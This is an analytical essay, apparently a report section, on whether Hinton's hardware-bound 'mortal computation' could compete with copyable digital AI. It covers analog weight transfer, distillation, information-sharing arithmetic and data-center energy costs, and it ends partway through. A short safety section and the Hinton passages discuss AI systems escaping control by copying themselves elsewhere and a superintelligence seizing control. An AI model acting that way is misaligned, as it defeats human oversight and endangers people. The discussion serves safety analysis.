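# Could hardware-bound AI compete with copyable digital AI in a race?

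## What hardware-bound AI is and what it would have to compete with

Hardware-bound AI is AI whose learned knowledge works only on the physical device that learned it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed the idea in 2022 and calls it "mortal computation", because the knowledge dies with the device. Nearly all AI in use today is copyable AI, whose knowledge is stored as a file of numbers that works identically on any suitable digital machine. Hardware-bound machines could need much less electricity, and some people expect them to be safer. But they would have to compete with systems that a developer can run in thousands of identical copies at once.

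### Neural networks in brief

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units loosely modeled on nerve cells. Each unit adds up signals from the layer below and passes on a result. Every connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Hinton described a unit that detects a short vertical edge in a picture. Its connections to three pixels on the left have large positive weights, and its connections to three pixels on the right have large negative ones. Equal brightness on both sides cancels out and leaves the unit off, while a bright left side and a dim right side switch it on. Later layers combine edges into possible beaks and eyes, and then combine those into birds. Everything the network has learned about birds is stored in its weights.

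Training sets a model's weights. The crudest method Hinton describes starts with random weights, raises one slightly, and checks on a few hundred pictures whether the answers improve. For a picture of a bird, the probability assigned to "bird" might rise from 50 percent to 50.001 percent. Doing this for billions of weights would take far too long, so developers use backpropagation, which calculates how every weight should change in one backward pass through the network. The first stage of training a leading model still takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

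Inference is the computation a trained network does to answer a question, using the weights it already has. Each answer costs little compared with a training run, but there are a great many answers. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, put inference at more than 90 percent of the total energy and cost for some systems at scale.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, without access to the teacher's weights. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a network that classifies a picture as a dog also gives a probability of 0.06 to "wolf", 0.02 to "fox" and 0.0001 to "cat". A student that learns to reproduce all these numbers learns something about how animals resemble one another, which the label "dog" alone would leave out. Distillation can be quick and use little compute,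 but it needs a teacher that can already do the task.

### Why digital weights copy and analog weights may not

A digital computer represents numbers in binary digits, so its circuits only have to distinguish a high voltage from a low one. Two chips may differ slightly in every transistor and still give the same result. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) describes the instruction set architecture, the layer that makes software portable. It specifies the operations a processor can carry out, and programs refer only to those operations. The manufacturer decides how a given chip performs them.

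Copyable AI is a strong competitor because its copies can share what they learn. A developer can load one weight file onto thousands of machines, give each machine different data, and average the resulting weight changes. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, credits this weight sharing for the breadth of what chatbots know, and leans toward the view that digital systems learn better. In his account, they also use a lot of energy and need very precise fabrication.

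An analog computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity. In one common design, each weight is stored as the conductance of a tiny component, and the current through the component equals voltage times conductance. The multiplication therefore happens where the weight is stored, which saves the energy of fetching it from a separate memory. But no two components are manufactured exactly alike, and an analog circuit doesn't round away the differences.

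Suppose the same edge detector is built on two analog chips, A and B. The positive connections come out 3 percent too strong on chip A and 3 percent too weak on chip B. Training chip A in place, which means adjusting it according to its own measured behavior, will lower its positive settings to about 0.97. Since 1.03 × 0.97 is almost exactly 1, the detector on chip A then works as intended. If those settings are copied to chip B, its positive connections have a real strength of 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. An edge whose left side is 5 percent brighter than its right will switch on the detector on chip A but not the one on chip B, because 1.05 × 0.94 is less than 1. Chip B would have detected that edge with the uncorrected settings.

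So a correction that helps one chip can make another worse. Suppose the errors of different chips are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². With uncorrected settings, the expected squared error on any chip is σ². Settings that fully correct chip A subtract A's error, so using them on chip B leaves B's error minus A's, and the expected squared error is 2σ². *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (Bashir, Behera and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for small chips that compute with light. If tuning can remove a fraction *f* of the average squared error, the tuned chip keeps (1 − *f*) times the original average squared error, and other chips of the same design get (1 + *f*) times as much. In the paper's simulations, the formula held well when the chips differed moderately, but less well when they differed more.

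### Mortal computation

Hinton suggests that chip designers stop suppressing such differences, which they normally treat as faults. If a machine learns what to do instead of following a program, nobody needs to know exactly how each component behaves, provided the learning procedure can exploit the device's quirks without an accurate model of them. Devices could then be made less precisely and use much less power. The learned weights suit only one device, however, and the knowledge is lost when that device fails. An older machine can teach a younger one to mimic its outputs, but Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

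Kleiner turns the idea into a definition. A computation is *immortal* if there is a class of reference computations from which it can be built by ordering them and feeding the results of some into others, and *mortal* otherwise. An ordinary program's reference computations are the operations in an instruction set, which a machine must be able to carry out to run the program. Chip A's trained settings have no such reference computations, because what "0.97" does depends on the component it controls. Kleiner wrote the definition for an argument about consciousness, but it applies equally well here.

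It is a definition by exclusion, and Kleiner admits that nobody yet has a constructive one. Kleiner also sees two ways to read Hinton. A mortal computation could be an ordinary computation that no outside programmer knows in full, or it could depend on physical properties that an ordinary computation could not have. The difference matters for copying. If the obstacle is ignorance, enough measurement of both chips should in principle let an engineer translate the settings of one into settings for the other, and the question becomes how much effort the measurement would take. If the obstacle is physical, better instruments might not help.

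The available experiments look more like the first case. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, simulated a partly optical network that reads handwritten digits. When they trained it with its own imperfect chip in the loop, its accuracy was 92.3 percent on that chip, but the same settings were 58.6 percent accurate on other chips with errors of similar size. They then tried a training method that looks for settings that work almost as well when changed slightly, and those settings were 95.2 percent accurate on other chips.

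Bashir and colleagues found much the same in a simulated test on banknote authentication. Settings fitted to one chip scored at least 99.9 percent on that chip but 67.9 percent on unseen chips at the highest variability tested, which is not far above guessing between two answers. Settings trained on an average over many simulated chips scored 93.7 percent. At low variability, even the single-chip settings stayed above 99.5 percent across chips.

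These tasks were run on simulated chips and are far simpler than what a language model does, but the results suggest that whether knowledge is bound to its hardware depends on the training method as well as the device. Shared settings can be less accurate, however. In a different task, where the chip had to reproduce a mathematical operation exactly, Bashir and colleagues achieved a relative error of about one in a million with a chip's own settings, while the shared settings were off by 8.5 percent on average at a modest level of variability. Settings that work tolerably on every chip cannot make full use of any one chip's quirks, and Hinton accepted mortality in order to use those quirks.

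### Four degrees of copyability

Kleiner's definition has only two categories, mortal and immortal. A finer scale is more useful for a question about competition, because developers care about how much each additional working copy costs.

| Degree | What reaches the second machine | What each further copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact file copy | The weights, unchanged | Copying a file |
| Copy with recalibration | The weights, then adjusted to the new device | Measurement or fine-tuning on every device |
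| Transfer only by teaching | Outputs to imitate | A training run on every device |
| No transfer | Nothing of use | Learning from scratch |

Digital AI allows exact file copies. Most analog chips that now run neural networks belong one row down. Ulmann and colleagues explain that the conductances programmed into such a chip deviate from the intended values, so the network needs at least some fine-tuning on the system that will run it, and perhaps more later as the weights drift. They report that this is also called "mortal computation", a looser use of the term than Hinton's, since most of the knowledge survives the move. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* describes a way for engineers to anticipate and correct the errors while programming the weights into analog memory. The robust settings of Xu and colleagues fall between the first two rows, because the file works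 on other chips without adjustment but with some loss.

Hinton has in mind transfer by teaching alone, which is distillation. The student device has to learn its own weights, and it can learn only what shows up in the teacher's answers.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) gives the strictest definition, in which a mortal computer's software has no meaning without the hardware that instantiates it. Even under this definition, one machine might still teach another, because the second could imitate the first's outputs without sharing any of its internals. Transfer seems likely to fail completely only for knowledge about the device itself, such as chip A's 3 percent correction, which is useless to chip B.

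Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't necessarily stop their owner from copying them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a spectrum of protections. At one end, the weights are encrypted and only authorized hardware can decrypt them. In the middle, a circuit-level fingerprint ties correct execution to a particular piece of silicon. At the far end, the model is inseparable from its chip. Encryption stops a thief, but the owner holds the key and can still make as many copies as before, so an encrypted digital model still counts as an exact file copy on the scale above. Each machine in the later cases also falls somewhere on that scale, and its position often determines how far a result about one machine applies to another.

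### The case for safety

The properties that make hardware-bound AI awkward to deploy are also the basis for hoping it would be safer. One worry about advanced AI is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A hardware-bound system that got loose could not start up elsewhere within minutes, as a copyable one could, because the file it sent would not work on other hardware. A thief who broke into the developer's network could not steal a working weight file either. The number of systems could grow only as fast as people built new devices and trained or taught each one, which would leave more time to notice trouble and switch machines off.

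### The argument to be tested

Against this hope stands a short argument that the safety benefit, real or not, will never arrive by itself:

1. Hardware-bound AI costs capability.
2. Competitors avoid costs of that kind.
3. So no competitor will adopt hardware-bound AI alone.
4. So its safety benefit is moot unless competitors coordinate.

The capability, time or money that a developer gives up for a safer design is sometimes called a safety tax, and the argument is that this tax is too high for anyone in a race to accept voluntarily. That is plausible, but it depends on how capability is measured and who receives the benefits. A developer who can buy more chips but not more electricity cares about capability per watt, and might prefer a machine that a rival with spare power would reject. Some of the benefits also go to the adopter. Protection against theft benefits whoever owns the machine,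 so a developer or a state that feared spies enough might adopt hardware-bound AI out of self-interest and accept some loss of capability. Slowing the spread of dangerous systems is different, because it does little good if others keep running copyable ones.

Most of the cases concern the claim that hardware-bound AI is less capable. Hinton's comparison of analog and digital intelligence gives the general reasons. A one-gigawatt data center shows what the energy saving could be worth, and a single training run shows what a developer loses without copies. Two kinds of hardware, analog chips that run digitally trained models and computers that learn through their own physics, show how much of the saving is available at each degree of copyability. A formal model of an AI race and the record of the leading developers help show whether competitors avoid such losses. The rivalry between the United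 States and China tests the conclusion that nobody would adopt hardware-bound AI alone, in the setting where the fear of theft is greatest. An agreement enforced in hardware tests the final step of the argument, since the safety benefit could return if rivals found a way to bind one another.

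## Hinton's comparison of analog and digital intelligence

Hinton proposed mortal computers in 2022 as a way to save energy. Within a year he had concluded that digital computers, despite the power they use, probably learn better. He never withdrew the claim about energy, but he came to think it mattered less than the ability, unique to digital computers, to pool what thousands of identical copies have learned.

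### A change of mind

Hinton's 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, was mainly about a way for neural networks to learn without backpropagation. In the part on mortal computation, which Kleiner quotes, he wrote that the learned settings "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". So he knew when he proposed mortal computers that they would be hard to copy.

By May 2023 his view had changed. In the abstract of a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence" (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), he still offered to describe one learning algorithm for analog hardware. But he concluded that digital systems, at large scale, are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains and could soon surpass people in intelligence. In the abstract of a similar talk, he did not mention a particular analog algorithm and warned that people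 probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control.

Hinton later called the change an "epiphany". In a newspaper interview reposted by Today in the Markets, he said AI models could act as "hive minds" that share what they learn, which made him think they might be a better form of intelligence. He left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks.

Hinton has kept to this view and repeated it in a January 2026 lecture in Hobart, Australia, which is summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). His most recent reported remarks are about timing and control. In October he gave humanity "a couple of years" to adapt to the beings it is creating, as Constantin reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). In November he conceded that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

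The safety remedies Hinton now favors have little to do with hardware. In a June 2026 interview, covered in *Hinton吹哨了* by the technology writer 听雨 (2026), he was somewhat more hopeful than a year or two earlier because he thought designers might build AI systems that care about people, or systems that only make predictions and cannot act. He proposed hardware-bound AI to save energy, so his views offer little support for recommending it as a safety measure.

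### The argument in steps

Hinton first argues that a machine that learns from examples can use imprecise, low-power analog circuits, but its settings will then suit only one device. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he added that an analog system works a bit differently each time. Two analog devices would therefore behave slightly differently even if a factory could make them alike.

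Without exact copying, every new device has to be taught. Hinton considers this slow, but he may be too pessimistic about present-day hardware. When Xu and colleagues copied settings between simulated optical chips, the receiving chips still identified more than half of the handwritten digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. A new device might start from a rough copy like that and need less teaching.

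Digital copies can use weight sharing instead, in which every copy adopts the average of all the copies' weight changes. Hinton calls this "very democratic" in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Weight sharing works because each weight has the same function in every copy.

Averaging may not work on analog devices. The edge detectors on chips A and B had opposite errors of 3 percent, so in-place training would lower the settings on chip A to about 0.97 and raise those on chip B to about 1.03. Averaging would return both to 1.00, where they started, and wipe out both corrections. Lessons about the outside world might survive averaging better than lessons about the device, but an analog network that exploits its own quirks mixes the two in the same settings.

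The last step in Hinton's argument concerns backpropagation, which works backward from an error to the weights that caused it. In a chain of two connections with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, joined by a unit with response curve *f*, an input *x* produces the output *w*₂ · *f*(*w*₁*x*). A small change in *w*₁ alters the output by *w*₂ · *f*′(*w*₁*x*) · *x* times that change, where *f*′ is the slope of the curve. So to adjust *w*₁ correctly, the computer needs both *w*₂ and the slope of the unit's response curve.

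A digital computer has the strengths and slopes in memory. An analog chip's real values differ from the designer's figures, and the errors multiply from layer to layer. If each of 100 layers passed on a signal 3 percent more strongly than the designer assumed, the calculated effect of a weight in the first layer would be wrong by a factor of about 19. If the errors were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be closer to 30 percent.

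The crude method of nudging one weight and checking the result avoids this problem because it needs no model of the device. But it needs a separate measurement for every weight, so a network with a trillion weights would need about a trillion measurements to get what backpropagation calculates in one backward pass. Nudging all the weights randomly at once doesn't solve this, because each measurement gives a single number that mixes the effects of all the weights, and the number of measurements needed for a given accuracy still grows with the size of the network. Backpropagation, in Hinton's words, "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

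### What a trillion bits are worth

In the interview transcribed by Digital Watch, Hinton estimated that a person conveys about 100 bits in a sentence, while copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their weight changes. That is at least ten billion times as many bits as in a sentence.

The ratio changes from talk to talk. In Hobart, according to Stellar Moments, he compared a billion bits with 100, a ratio of ten million to one. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, from June 2025, he wrote that digital systems are "millions of times" more efficient than people at sharing information. In a lecture at Queen's University, also summarized by Stellar Moments, he put the figure at billions of times. The number depends mostly on how large a model he has in mind. It measures the information that copies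 exchange, which can be very different from what they learn.

Suppose 10,000 copies each read 1,000 different sentences. At 100 bits a sentence, each copy takes in 100,000 bits. It then sends the others a change to a trillion weights, which at one bit per weight is ten million times as much data. But it calculated that change from the sentences and from weights that all the other copies already had, so the change can't contain more new information about the world than the sentences did. Any other copy could have read the same sentences and calculated the same change.

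After one exchange of what they have learned, each of the 10,000 copies benefits from ten million sentences, though it has read only 1,000 of them. Because there are 10,000 copies, they learn at most 10,000 times as fast as one copy would alone, however many bits they exchange.

Hinton's illustrations fit this smaller number. At Queen's he asked the audience to imagine a thousand students who each take one course and share their weights, so that after a few years each knows the content of a thousand courses, a gain of a factor of a thousand rather than billions. In his University of Bristol abstract, Hinton gives the millions-fold advantage in sharing as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

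A factor of thousands is still a huge advantage, so Hinton's argument still holds after the correction. But the correction changes what a hardware-bound machine lacks, which is the ability to leave the reading to others and receive the resulting skill. Its owner can send it any text, recording or set of problems that a digital model could use. A group of such machines could specialize instead, as people do, with each machine learning one field and answering the others' questions. That would avoid a lot of repeated learning, although no single machine could combine ideas from every field.

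People are also a poor model for analog machines, because the machines would not have to teach each other in sentences. A language model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary each time it chooses the next word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries and 16 bits for each probability, a teacher could pass on 32 million bits during a 20-word sentence, instead of 100. Most of those probabilities are close to zero and would teach the student little, so this figure deserves the same suspicion as Hinton's trillion. Teaching between machines could still be much faster than teaching between people, but we can't infer much about how much faster from the slowness of human education.

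### "If energy is not a constraint"

Hinton said that digital intelligence would surpass biological systems if energy costs were not a constraint, according to TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks*. He was speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, a date reported by Jin and Qian (2025) in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. A month earlier in Toronto, an audience member, justunsix, recorded a similar conclusion in *Frontiers of AI*, that digital computation is preferable if energy is available. Both accounts paraphrase Hinton.

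They differ on whether the constraint is the price of energy or its supply. Electricity is only one of a data center's costs, so an operator might be able to pay any likely bill but still be unable to get a larger grid connection. Hinton's condition would hold for that operator if it concerns price, but not if it concerns supply.

Even where energy is scarce, analog machines don't necessarily have the advantage, because they have to repeat work that digital copies divide among themselves. Suppose that processing all the training material once takes energy *E* on digital hardware and *E*/*s* on analog hardware, where *s* is the saving factor. A group of *n* digital copies divides the material and uses *E* in total. With *n* analog devices, the first learns everything from scratch, and each of the others learns from it using a fraction *φ* of the energy the first one used. Their total is *E*(1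 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)/*s*, which is less than *E* only if *s* is greater than 1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*.

With 10,000 devices and teaching that takes 1 percent of the original effort, the analog group uses less energy for training only if *s* is greater than about 101. If teaching took as much effort as learning from scratch, *s* would have to be greater than 10,000.

Unlike in training, an analog device doesn't depend on other copies to save energy when it answers questions (inference). Suppose inference takes 90 percent of a digital system's energy, roughly the share that Ulmann and colleagues report for some systems at scale, and that analog devices reduce energy use by the same factor in inference as in training. The factor needed to break even then falls from about 101 to about 11 with fast teaching, and from 10,000 to about 1,000 without it.

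These inputs are illustrative, and the model leaves out the price of the devices and the energy that digital copies use to communicate. But the speed of teaching matters about as much as the efficiency of the circuits. The number of devices also matters, because an owner who needs only one machine has no copies to teach and benefits from any energy saving.

### Huszár's two objections

In May 2023, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, raised two objections to Hinton's argument. He argued that a model may learn little from each interaction, and that researchers' failure to find a good learning method for analog hardware is weak evidence that none exists.

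#### How much does each copy learn?

Averaging spreads what the copies have learned, so it helps little if each copy has learned almost nothing. Language models seem to need a lot of examples, since they train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. In Hobart, Hinton used the sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan" to show that a listener can work out a new word from one hearing. A trained model can do this too, but the conversation doesn't change its weights, so its copies have nothing to average unless the developer later trains the model on that conversation.

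Hinton has since given a partial answer, although he was not replying to Huszár. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he argued that language models can get much smarter "without a lot more data" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). A model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another belief. Something then has to change, so the model can learn from the contradiction without seeing anything new. Hinton compared this to AlphaGo, a program that began by imitating expert Go players and far surpassed them once it generated its own training data. On the morning he spoke, an AI had proved a theorem of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it.

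This answers much of the objection in fields where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. Each attempt may still teach very little, since a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" on a long proof carries at most one bit of information. But copies can make enormous numbers of attempts, and averaging gives all of them the resulting skill. The objection is stronger where feedback is slow or hard to interpret, as when a model gives advice and nobody finds out for a year whether it was good.

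Counting bits can also understate the value of learning, as it does in mathematics. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a proof contains no new information in the strict sense, yet finding one can take years. Copies that divide such a search share the results of computation more than experience of the world. A hardware-bound machine could also look for contradictions in its own beliefs and read any proof that other machines had found, but it would have to learn to find proofs through its own practice or through teaching.

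#### Is there a good analog learning method?

How strongly a failed search counts against the existence of a good analog method depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose someone initially gives a 50 percent chance that such a method exists. If the search had a 20 percent chance of finding an existing method, its failure should lower that probability to about 44 percent. With a 90 percent chance of finding one, failure should lower it to about 9 percent. The first case seems closer to the truth, because backpropagation works so well on digital chips that most developers have had little reason to look for anything else.

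The brain is evidence for Huszár's view. Hinton estimated in Hobart that GPT-5 has only about 1 percent as many connections as a human brain, so some learning procedure works in an analog network about a hundred times larger than GPT-5. But nobody knows exactly what that procedure is, and it may depend on features of living cells that engineers can't easily build.

Researchers have since trained several kinds of physical device in place on small tasks, so analog learning is possible. But Hinton's claim was about scaling, and a method that works well with a few thousand weights can still be far too slow with a trillion. AI systems that can find unexpected proofs may soon make the search for an analog learning method that scales more thorough. They might find one, and if they searched hard and failed, their failure would be much stronger evidence that none exists than the failure Hinton cited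 in 2023.

Finding such a method would address only one step of Hinton's argument. Analog devices could then learn as well as digital ones from the same material, but each would still have to do its own learning.

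## A one-gigawatt data center: what lower energy use is worth

Comparing the energy that analog and digital machines use leaves out what the machines cost. Most owners of AI hardware spend far more on the machines than on electricity, so even a computer that used no power would save them little. But an owner who can't get more electricity has a much better reason to buy analog machines.

### The electricity bill

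Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has modeled the cost of owning and running a typical large AI data center in the United States. Its computing equipment can draw up to 1 gigawatt (GW). A site of that size uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The total cost is $8.5 million per megawatt (MW) a year, or $8.5 billion a year for the whole center, including the price of the equipment and buildings spread over their lifetimes.

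Three inputs determine the electricity bill. The equipment draws 71 percent of its full power on average. For every unit of electricity the computers use, the center uses 1.14 units, because cooling and other overheads take the extra 0.14. Each kilowatt-hour (kWh) costs 8.34 cents. Since a year has 8,760 hours, the center uses

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh,

or 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh). That costs about $590 million, which is 7 percent of the total.

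If nothing else about the center changed, a machine that used no electricity would therefore save at most 7 percent of the total cost. One that used a tenth of the electricity would save 6.3 percent, and one that used a hundredth would save 6.9 percent. Going from a 10-fold to a 100-fold improvement would be a major engineering achievement, but it would save the owner only about $53 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the total cost.

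Such a small saving would be easy to lose elsewhere. The center's other costs are about $7.9 billion a year, and if they rose by 7.5 percent per unit of work, they would cancel the benefit of free electricity. The benefit would also disappear if the new machines did 7 percent less work than digital ones for the same non-electricity cost.

Hardware-bound machines might lose 7 percent of their working time just by learning. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its main scenario that AI chips last five years, and 7 percent of that is about four months. If teaching a device took longer than that over its lifetime, free electricity would not make up for the lost work.

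How long the equipment lasts affects the cost even more. In Epoch's model, the center would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted only three years. The extra $4.5 billion is more than seven times the electricity bill. For hardware-bound machines, a shorter life would also mean teaching replacements more often.

Higher electricity prices would strengthen the case for analog machines, but only slowly. Electricity would have to cost more than $1.10 per kWh, about 13 times the price in the model, before it made up half of the total cost.

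### Buildings, cooling and substations

The 7 percent ceiling is too low, however, because a center that draws less power can also have a smaller substation, fewer backup generators and less cooling. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* puts the cost of the building and its supporting systems at about $11.3 million per MW of computing equipment in 2026. Most of that pays for supplying power and removing heat.

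Epoch converts the price of facilities into an annual cost by multiplying it by 0.13, its capital recovery factor, which accounts for the limited life of the facilities and the return investors expect. Applying the same factor to Groww's figure gives about $1.47 million per MW a year, or $1.47 billion for the center. Adding electricity brings the costs that depend on power to about $2.06 billion a year, or 24 percent of the total.

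| Electricity per unit of work | Saving on electricity alone | Rise in other costs that cancels it | Saving if facilities shrink too | Rise in other costs that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6.3% | 6.7% | 22% | 29% |
| One hundredth | 6.9% | 7.4% | 24% | 32% |
| None | 7.0% | 7.5% | 24% | 32% |

The higher ceiling is an overestimate, because it assumes that the whole building would shrink in proportion to the power, and even a computer that drew no power would need floor space. But the figure of $11.3 million looks about right. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of total spending. Other figures in the article imply a total of roughly $30 billion or slightly more per GW, so a third would be $10 or $11 million per MW.

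A new chip alone could not achieve these savings, because the chips that do the main AI calculations use only about 40 percent of a data center's power. In Epoch AI's breakdown of power use at peak operation, each watt these chips use requires another 0.53 watts for the rest of the server. Switches and other computing equipment bring the total to 1.74 watts, and cooling and electrical losses bring it to 2.44 watts.

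Suppose an analog chip replaced the main AI chip and used no power, while the rest of the computing equipment stayed the same. The power for computing would fall from 1.74 watts to 0.74. If cooling and losses fell in proportion, the center would need 57 percent less power, making it about 2.3 times as efficient. The most that could be saved in total would therefore be about 14 percent, rather than 24 percent. A chip that used a tenth of the power, instead of none, would make the center 2.1 times as efficient.

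An analog design might save more if it also replaced other parts of the server or moved less data between machines. But the energy saving that engineers can measure for the chip alone in a laboratory can be many times larger than the saving on the data center's electricity bill.

### When an operator cannot get more power

All these calculations assume that the owner can buy as much electricity as it wants. A power-limited operator can buy more chips but has no electricity to run them. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) describes this as a case in which the scarcer of two resources, power and chips, determines how much work gets done. If *P* is the available power, *e* is the work done per unit of energy and *H* is the rate of work the installed hardware could sustain with unlimited power, then

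output = the smaller of *P* × *e* and *H*.

For a power-limited operator, *P* × *e* is the smaller number. Machines that are *k* times as efficient multiply it by *k*, so the operator can do up to *k* times as much work with the same grid connection. But the operator also has to raise *H* by buying more hardware.

Suppose the work done by Epoch's center sells for $17 billion a year, twice what it costs, and that analog machines would make the whole center twice as efficient. Suppose also that their higher price exactly cancels the savings on electricity and facilities, so each unit of work costs the same on either kind of machine. An operator that can get more power gains nothing by choosing analog, because it could expand just as cheaply with digital machines. An operator limited to 1 GW can double its output by choosing analog, which raises its profit from $8.5 billion to $17 billion a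 year. The extra profit is about 14 times the center's electricity bill.

A power-limited operator could pay even more for the machines. Under the same assumptions, and with facilities sized by power, an operator with plenty of electricity would accept other costs per unit of work up to 16 percent higher than with digital machines. The power-limited operator would still break even if those costs were 82 percent higher. It would then be spending three times as much as before for the same profit, so in practice it would want a much lower price.

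This is the strongest economic case for analog machines. Doubling the efficiency of a whole center makes a large difference, so the case doesn't require a 100-fold improvement. It does require that the price of AI services not fall much as supply grows, and that the operator have billions of dollars a year for extra hardware.

The hardware also has to be available. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of the fast memory used with AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. Analog chips that store weights in their own components might need less of this memory, but manufacturers would have to make enormous numbers of them. Greater energy efficiency would do little to raise output for operators who are short of chips rather than power, which Hazy Research considers the usual situation in China.

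### Is power scarce enough?

Many people in the industry believe power will be the limit. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said the company would build larger training clusters if it could get the energy. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) quotes both, but argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the difficulty is connecting new users and power plants to the grid.

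#### Forecasts of demand

Data centers used about 485 TWh worldwide in 2025. In a report earlier in 2026, the IEA expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030, and by November its forecast was about 1,000 TWh, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026). AI accounts for most of the expected growth. In the IEA data in *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (Our World in Data, 2026), AI-focused data centers go from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030, while all others go from 330 TWh to 480 TWh.

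Forecasts of data center electricity use in the United States vary widely. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares several other forecasts for 2030, including 426 TWh from an earlier IEA report and 383 to 793 TWh from the Electric Power Research Institute.

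Smith and colleagues base their forecast mainly on expected deliveries of computing equipment and don't model departures from current trends, such as changes in the availability of grid power. Their figure is therefore closer to what the equipment would use if operators could power all of it. A high forecast does not by itself show that power will be scarce. Analog machines would be most valuable if the grid could not deliver that much power.

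#### Delays in connecting to the grid

*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" under construction in its November 2026 outlook, with a planned capacity of about 50 GW. A data center takes two or three years to build, O'Sullivan reports, but a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long. In several major markets, announced data centers would need more power than the whole local electricity system supplies at its peak.

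NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellations, mainly because electrical equipment is scarce. Buyers now wait up to four or five years for transformers, compared with two to two and a half years before the AI boom. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centers because its grid can't carry the load.

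The length of the queues for grid connections exaggerates the problem, because many developers request connections in several places but intend to use only one. In October 2025, requests for data centers in Texas totaled 143.5 GW, although the state's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 GW at once. Works in Progress reports that applicants in the United States have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests they have made since 2000.

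#### Paying for a way around the grid

Ostrovsky (2026) is more optimistic in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview published by Epoch. Energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

The cost model helps explain why an operator would use its own turbines. If their electricity cost three times as much as grid power, the center's total cost would rise by about $1.2 billion a year, or 14 percent. The profitable operator in the earlier example would lose $8.5 billion in profit by waiting a year for a grid connection, about seven times that annual increase.

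But other companies may not be able to do the same. Turbines are scarce as well, and unless factories can quickly make more, one operator's purchase leaves fewer for the others. The IEA also finds that a data center with its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, to keep the supply reliable as the load varies. It expects such plants to provide 15 to 27 GW for data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, and doubts that they are necessarily a faster way for the industry as a whole to get power.

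A cheaper solution may be to use the existing grid differently. Grids are built to meet a few hours of very high demand each year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that data centers could make 76 GW of this capacity available by cutting their annual energy use by 0.25 percent at peak times, the equivalent of switching off for about 22 hours a year. Worldwide, IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more flexible connections and better grid technology could make room for up to 1,600 GW of delayed projects, including power plants and storage as well as data centers. Ostrovsky cautions that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Still, it would be a much smaller change than replacing all their computers with a new kind of machine.

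Some operators are limited by power, but most of them probably won't be for long at any one site. If a substation takes two or three years longer to build than the data center it serves, analog machines have to be on sale during those years to benefit from the shortage. The shortage could last longer across the industry, because demand keeps growing. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and new sites could run short of power even as older ones get enough.

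### Digital machines are also becoming more efficient

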